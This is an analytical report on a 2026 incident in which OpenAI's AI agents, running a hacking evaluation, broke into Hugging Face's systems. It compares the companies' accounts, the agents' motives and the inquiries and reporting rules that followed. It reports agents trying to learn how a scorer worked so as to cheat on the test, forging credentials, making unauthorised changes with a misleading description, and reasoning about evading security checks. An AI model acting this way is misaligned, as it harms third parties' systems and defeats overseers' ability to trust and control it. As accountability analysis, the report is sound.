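These accounts are not fully independent. OpenAI said on 28 July that it was contributing to Hugging Face's post-mortem, so their later accounts may agree partly because the two companies shared evidence. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, but they relied on data that OpenAI gave them.

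Sharing evidence did not immediately fill every gap. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Forlini (2026) pointed out that Hugging Face's timeline mentioned a package proxy without naming Artifactory. On 29 July, it was still unclear when OpenAI had realised its models were responsible.

The next table lists the main claims that changed or still conflict. Where two sources conflict and neither clearly replaces the other, the table puts the earlier publication first, or Hugging Face's time before OpenAI's.

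| Claim | First version | Later or competing version | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the hostile datasets did | Ran code in two ways | One disclosed files and the other ran code | Corrected |
| Attacker | One "autonomous AI agent system" | About 700 agents | Refined |
| Unreleased model | "Pre-release" | Never intended for release | Corrected |
| Launchpad | "Other parties' infrastructure" | One customer's application on Modal | Clarified |
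| Who detected the activity | OpenAI, "internally" | Hugging Face on its own servers, and OpenAI on its own network | Clarified |
| Motive | To get test solutions | Mainly to learn how the test was scored | Disputed |
| First contact between the companies | 16 July | 17 July | Minor conflict |
| First root command on the launchpad, 9 July | 04:01 UTC | 11:34 UTC | Unresolved |
| Login for the launchpad | A weak key | None required, but agents shared a key | Unresolved |
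| Working tokens found on 10 July | 14 | Two | Unresolved |
| Hugging Face credentials that OpenAI found on 20 July | Already revoked | Two already replaced | Unresolved |

### Boundaries and wording

The disagreement about Modal was over whether the agents had broken into its hosting service or into a customer's application running on it. Schneier quotes the earlier version of Hugging Face's timeline, in which the agents reached their launchpad through "other parties' infrastructure". That wording could mean that they had broken into a cloud provider, and Modal objected. Forlini reported that Hugging Face "quietly updated" the timeline on 29 July. The new wording made clear that the agents had entered the customer's application and not the hosting service, but their actions on the launchpad were the same in both versions.

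Forlini's timeline dates the start of the attack to 9 July. The campaign as a whole did begin that day, but the attack on Hugging Face's production servers began on 11 July.

The phrase "pre-release model" caused a different misunderstanding. OpenAI may have meant only that the model was unreleased, but the phrase suggested that it would soon become a product. A week later, OpenAI called it an internal research prototype that it had never planned to release to the public. The number of models involved is also easy to misread. OpenAI's first statement described the models involved as "including" two, and its president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune that the company had mentioned only two of a combination of models. The August report names two types of model in the attack on Hugging Face, and a third only in the events inside OpenAI on 19 July. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out a small contribution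 from other models.

Hugging Face's phrase "two code-execution paths" was wrong, because the HDF5 file did not run any of the agents' code. Elastic says that the timeline of 27 July "clarifies" the two routes, but the timeline also corrects this mistake. As quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, it describes both as "injection vectors", and Hugging Face's introduction to it calls them "initial-access vectors". Either term can cover an attack that only reads files.

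Hugging Face published its first statement three days after cutting off the agents, so it may not yet have distinguished the two techniques. Both used the same loader, and the agents eventually ran code through it.

### What each company could see

Hugging Face saw mainly one launchpad and described a single attacker, but its first statement also mentioned "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes". This was closer to the truth than OpenAI's reference five days later to "an AI agent". OpenAI already knew by then that its agents had been communicating with each other, because its staff had disabled 311 repositories the day before that the agents used for messages. OpenAI wrote "an AI agent" in a summary of Hugging Face's disclosure, so it may have been repeating Hugging Face's description of the attacker.

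The figure of 700 counts every agent that took part at any point, not the number attacking at once. Wijk and colleagues found that, of 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack, more than 90% (at least 480) joined in. Fewer would have been sending commands to Hugging Face at any one moment.

The statements about detection also mixed up two events. OpenAI described how its models had found a way to run code on Hugging Face's servers, then wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". A reader could easily think that OpenAI had discovered the attack on Hugging Face. According to the August report, OpenAI's alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July and concerned activity on its own network that had played no part in that attack. By then, Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion and announced it.

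OpenAI's statement did credit Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack there, so the sentence was misleading rather than simply false. On 27 June and 5 July, before the attack on Hugging Face began, OpenAI had also received alerts about agents' behaviour. It now says some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The Record wrote that it was unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack if Hugging Face had not used an open-weight model to analyse it. The August report suggests that OpenAI would at least have found the evidence, because the trail that led its investigators to the Hugging Face credentials did not depend on Hugging Face's announcement. They would then have contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials disabled. But without Hugging Face's earlier work, nobody could have told OpenAI that an attacker had already used two of the credentials.

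People also drew different conclusions about how cautious the agents were. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He noted that it sent every destructive request to the cloud service with a setting that simulates the action without carrying it out.

That observation covers only requests to the cloud service. OpenAI reports that agents also created a high-privilege container in one of Hugging Face's clusters and changed one of its private code repositories before someone closed the proposed change. Wijk and colleagues call that proposal malicious and its description deliberately innocuous. So the agents may have avoided deleting things in the cloud, but they were willing to make other unauthorised changes and mislead people about them.

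### Were the agents looking for answers?

In its first statement, OpenAI described its models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". In August, OpenAI still wrote that the agents had "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". Wijk and colleagues disagreed, concluding the same day that learning how the test was scored was a more important motive than stealing answers.

Their explanation starts with the "flag", a string an agent submits to prove it has completed a task. Within hours of setting up their main message board on 8 July, agents had worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could produce a correct one for any task. They entered Hugging Face's servers about two days later.

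The agents thought the flags they already had were not enough, because they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They broke into Hugging Face largely in the hope that records of other test runs there would help them understand and fool this scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI was not using such a scorer, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had.

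OpenAI's figures support this explanation. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A task that is impossible to solve as intended has no genuine solution to steal. One important coordinating agent also hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be running the programs the agents had to attack, which would let the agents swap them for easier ones. It seemed to drop the idea when other agents found no connection.

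The files the agents took do not show whether they wanted solutions or clues about scoring. The search for Hugging Face credentials began after an agent noticed a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at CyberGym, a similar set of tasks. Such a dataset could contain both, so an agent with either motive would have wanted it. Different agents may also have wanted different things. Swarm traces found that agents searched Hugging Face's Slack, the company's internal chat, for information about their evaluation. Staff messages are unlikely to contain worked solutions to hacking tasks, but they might mention how a test works.

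Wijk and colleagues' version is therefore better supported, although both versions describe cheating. Neither settles whether the attack worked. OpenAI's report says that the agents "successfully completed" their objectives. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents lost interest partly because Hugging Face had yielded so little that would help them trick the scorer. The researchers don't know whether the agents would eventually have succeeded, since many stopped running abruptly on 12 July. The agents achieved their objective if it was to get private test files, but there is little evidence that they managed to trick the scorer.

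OpenAI's first statement also said the models chained flaws to get solutions "directly from Hugging Face's production database". The August report describes private files, rows from private datasets and limited results from a database, but does not say that the database contained solutions.

### Conflicts that remain

Willison's summary of OpenAI's Black Hat talk dates the first contact between OpenAI and Hugging Face to 16 July, whereas OpenAI's report dates it to 17 July. Both could be right if OpenAI wrote on the evening of 16 July in San Francisco, when it was already 17 July in UTC. Alternatively, Willison may have grouped the contact with Hugging Face's announcement because one led to the other. The date matters little, because OpenAI was only asking as a customer whether its data was safe.

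The times for the launchpad are harder to reconcile. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the first root command (one run with the highest level of permission) that Hugging Face recovered is from 04:01 UTC on 9 July. OpenAI's table lists 08:30 as the time when agents first ran any code on the launchpad, which conflicts with the earlier time because running a root command is itself running code. OpenAI also dates the first "confirmed" root access to 11:34, but that difference alone might only mean that OpenAI couldn't confirm anything earlier.

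A time zone mistake could explain the disagreement, but a seven-hour error should have been obvious when Hugging Face matched the launchpad's logs with its own over several days. California was seven hours behind UTC, so if Hugging Face's times were in California time, its time for the first root command would become 11:01 UTC, about half an hour before OpenAI's.

OpenAI's table also supports the earlier time. At 03:32 an agent shared full instructions for attacking the application, and it had probably tried them first. Hugging Face's time is therefore somewhat more likely to be correct, and OpenAI may have missed the earliest entry.

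The same instructions came with a key, although OpenAI's main text says the application required no login. Willison's summary of the talk mentions "a weak API key", which makes it more likely that the key had some function. The application may have required an easily obtained key, which OpenAI may have considered equivalent to no login.

Wijk and colleagues write that the agent found "two working credentials" on the morning of 10 July, but OpenAI counts 14 valid tokens. Both sources put the discovery at about 09:40, so they are almost certainly describing the same event. The agent referred in its reasoning to "multiple accounts" and said that all the tokens of a certain form were valid, which fits 14 better than two. Wijk and colleagues added the episode to their report after leaving OpenAI's offices, when they could no longer check the transcript. The agent may have tested two tokens first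 and the rest shortly afterwards.

The most consequential disagreement is about whether the credentials that OpenAI found on 20 July still worked. Willison's summary says that Hugging Face had already revoked them. OpenAI's report says only that Hugging Face had replaced two of them, and doesn't give the total or say whether any others still worked. Hugging Face had announced on 16 July that it had revoked and replaced the affected credentials and was replacing others as a precaution. If some of those in the storage account still worked on 20 July, agents or anyone else who found them could have used them for a week after Hugging Face thought it had shut the intruder out.

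## Who can settle a disputed account

Hugging Face should be able to tell from its own records whether any of the credentials that OpenAI found on 20 July still worked. But outsiders would have to trust its answer, and Hugging Face would look better if it had already disabled them all. This problem often arises in disputes about intrusions, because the people with the best access to the evidence tend to have the most at stake.

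The table compares four kinds of judge. A subpoena is a legal order to hand over evidence or testify.

| Judge | Access to evidence | Independence | Power to compel evidence | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The companies involved | Full, but only to their own systems | None | Only over their own staff | Little, unless someone stole personal data |
| A forensic firm they hire | Whatever the client provides | Limited, since the client pays | None | None |
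| Reviewers they invite | Whatever the company agrees to share | Partial | None | None, unless agreed in advance |
| Official bodies and courts | Whatever they know to ask for | Usually high, though officials may have political aims | Often, by subpoena | Varies |

### The companies' own accounts

In July, OpenAI said it was reviewing the incident with external advisers and would publish a technical report, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's own Safety and Security Committee, rather than an outside body, oversaw the review. Platformer notes that OpenAI was not required to publish as much detail as it did in August.

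A company's statement is most believable when it makes the company look bad. For example, OpenAI reported that on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, its on-call staff investigated an alert about the agents and advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. OpenAI could have left this out. Statements that limit the damage deserve more caution, even when two companies agree on them, as Modal and OpenAI did about the launchpad.

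### CrowdStrike's work for OpenAI

OpenAI says it engaged advisers, including CrowdStrike, to "validate key findings" and suggest improvements. Elsewhere in its report, OpenAI lists CrowdStrike among the experts who assisted its outside lawyers. The introduction doesn't specify which findings CrowdStrike validated, what records it used or whether it disagreed with anything.

After an intrusion, companies often have forensic firms work through their lawyers, partly because US law may then let them withhold the forensic work from people who sue them. But in 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to give Mandiant's report on the bank's 2019 breach to customers who were suing the bank. The court found that Capital One would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway.

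A forensic firm has good reasons to be accurate, since its client needs to know where the intruders are and the firm's reputation depends on finding them. But the client usually decides what to publish. CrowdStrike's involvement is therefore evidence that OpenAI had expert help, but readers can't use it to check a particular date or number. A short signed statement from CrowdStrike, listing the findings it checked and the records it used, would be much more useful.

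### The terms METR and Redwood Research accepted

On 28 July, METR called for independent researchers to conduct, or at least review, investigations into serious misbehaviour by AI agents, as The Decoder reported. The next day, METR reached an agreement with OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the agents' behaviour in May and their break-ins on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The agreement listed seven questions, mostly about what the agents had done and why. OpenAI had added one of them, on whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

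The agreement did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the compromise, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. It also left out three topics from METR's post: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose during training.

The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. According to Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, the researchers warned that relying on OpenAI's models could weaken the investigation.

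The data arrived slowly:

- On their first visit, from 29 to 31 July, the researchers started with about 80 transcripts. OpenAI later added about 200, and it supplied the full copy of the message board late on the last day.
- On 3 August they proposed a broader set of data. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing set because collecting the rest would take much longer.
- After their second visit, on 5 and 6 August, they wrote in a draft that they might be missing important events.
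- On 12 August, after its own check had confirmed that most of the relevant activity was missing, OpenAI invited them back.
- They received a nearly complete set on their third visit, on 15 and 16 August, less than two weeks before publication.

OpenAI may have provided more data because the researchers, who had no power to demand it, could tell readers that they lacked it.

Wijk and colleagues never got to question the unreleased research model that had run about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. Wijk and colleagues therefore had to infer why the agents acted as they did from old transcripts, and could not rerun the model under different conditions to test their explanation.

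OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct excerpts from the agents' written reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version. Its feedback also led the researchers to change the report's structure, emphasis and tone.

The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing "important to our conclusions". Readers have to trust the researchers' judgement of what was important. One noted removal concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model, which would matter a great deal to anyone asking why the model behaved as it did.

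Wijk and colleagues estimate that "well over 95%" of the message board's activity between 7 and 13 July came from agents in their final set of transcripts. Because many transcripts had gaps, they estimate that they actually had a bit over 90% of the activity. Both estimates cover only that one message board during those dates, not how much of the whole incident the researchers saw.

### Was this an independent inquiry?

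In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". Some critics argued that the investigation should not be called independent. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed the questions, supplied the data and computing, and could remove material from the result. It can also decide whom to invite next time, so researchers who hope to return have a reason to soften their criticism even if nobody asks them to.

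Critics would prefer a body like the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents. It can subpoena evidence, and it doesn't need an airline's permission to publish.

The researchers partly concede this. They knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and they write that this concern "impacted judgment calls we made" while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They still stand by their substantive conclusions. They also say that OpenAI was very forthcoming and set a strong precedent by bringing in outsiders during a live investigation.

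OpenAI controlled the inquiry, as critics say, but there is little sign that it dictated the conclusions. The report contradicted OpenAI's account of the agents' main motive on the day both companies' findings came out, and it openly acknowledged its own errors. Its claims therefore deserve considerable weight, but nothing can safely be inferred from its omissions. For example, the report is good evidence that about 700 agents took part in the attack. The fact that it doesn't cover 14 to 19 July is not evidence that those days were uneventful, because OpenAI itself says that agents gained administrator control of some of its systems on 19 July.

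The agreement also didn't cover checking OpenAI's technical report. Where the two reports match, this is useful support. But CrowdStrike may have done the only outside check of many entries in OpenAI's table of events, and readers cannot examine that check.

### The stolen Microsoft key

An official inquiry can also fail to find out how an intruder got in. In 2024 the US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, reported on a 2023 intrusion into Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. Hackers whom the Board linked to China had obtained one of Microsoft's signing keys and used it to forge tokens, much as OpenAI's agents later did with Hugging Face's signing material. The hackers read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organisations.

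The Board found that Microsoft did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. In September 2023, Microsoft had publicly said that the hackers probably used an engineer's account to take the key from a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when a program fails. Microsoft later found no crash dump containing the key. It told the Board in November that its explanation was inaccurate, but did not correct the public version until March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about a correction.

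The Board could not issue subpoenas, so it depended on Microsoft's cooperation. Its questions and its plan to publish still helped get a false explanation corrected. It could not supply a better explanation because Microsoft had already said that it no longer had logs that could show the theft. A subpoena could not have recovered those logs, so a court would have faced the same gap.

The July intrusion left much better records. Investigators can trace the entry into Hugging Face's workers through both the agents' transcripts and the platform's logs. The Board, at least in its old form, cannot compare them because the US government dismissed all its members in January 2025.

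### What companies have to report

Three sets of rules specifically cover incidents involving advanced AI models. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act imposes no reporting duty until it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes how a developer can meet its legal duty under the AI Act to report serious incidents. The code is voluntary, but OpenAI has signed it.

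| Rules | What to report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases |
| RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | New York State, which is setting up an AI office in its Department of Financial Services |
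| EU code | Serious incidents | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and 2 to 15 days for other kinds of harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

None of these reports has to be public. They can alert officials, but an outsider trying to settle a dispute may never see them.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the July intrusion. In KQED's summary, the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The intrusion caused no known injuries and fell far short of the law's threshold for a catastrophe, which is death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage.

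KQED's conclusion is probably right, but its summary omits one category. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The exclusion for evaluations applies only to this category, and only to tests designed to elicit such deception, whereas ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking skill. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often reasoned about how to evade automated security checks, including OpenAI's.

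California could therefore argue that OpenAI had to report the incident by 4 August, 15 days after it linked its models to the intrusion. To succeed, the state would have to show that the developer was deceived and that the risk of catastrophe increased. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED that he still considers it strong but that the work is not finished.

The EU code fits the intrusion better because it explicitly covers cyberattacks. Its five-day deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved, so OpenAI would have had until 25 July. It is unclear whether the duty applied, because the AI Act covers models on the EU market and exempts research and testing before release. OpenAI never intended to release the main model. GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial product, but it ran only about 5% of the agents, with reduced safeguards.

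OpenAI may have reported the incident anyway. According to KQED, it told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but this doesn't establish whether the AI Office was one of them.

### Official inquiries into the July intrusion

The intrusion has led to several official inquiries in the United States, none of which depends on these reporting rules. On 4 August, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all records of the breach, including notes an agent had left for itself (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). This may be the most useful official step so far for reconstructing the intrusion, because it came while most of the evidence probably still existed.

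Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, subpoenaed OpenAI. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test* that his office is examining whether the company's safety controls and oversight violated state consumer protection law. Baker (2026) reported on 2 November, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that Delaware's Department of Justice had also served an investigative subpoena. The department had approved OpenAI's for-profit restructuring a year earlier.

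US Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation on 10 September, according to the Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup Hugging Face* (2026). Kapko (2026) reported in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that Hawley called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless", a strong judgement from someone who is only starting to gather evidence.

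The same day, Democrat Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they need to assess its models. OpenAI replied to both senators by pointing to its own investigation and published report. Companies do not have to answer a senator's letter, although congressional committees can issue subpoenas.

Hugging Face said in a statement quoted by Willison that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, told KQED that the same acts by a foreign state would probably violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. A prosecution over the July intrusion would be harder because the law generally requires intent, a model cannot stand trial, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack Hugging Face.

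These inquiries may never produce a better timeline. Alabama's attorney general can decide whether OpenAI broke consumer law without finding out when agents first took over the Modal container. Companies often settle such cases, sometimes without admitting anything or publishing the evidence.

Hugging Face and OpenAI could resolve most of the remaining conflicts over times and tokens themselves by comparing their logs and publishing the relevant entries. Subpoenas would be more useful for finding out what OpenAI's managers knew after the alert of 27 June and why they let the hacking evaluations resume on 7 July. The answers are probably in internal messages and people's memories, which neither METR nor Redwood Research had the power to demand.
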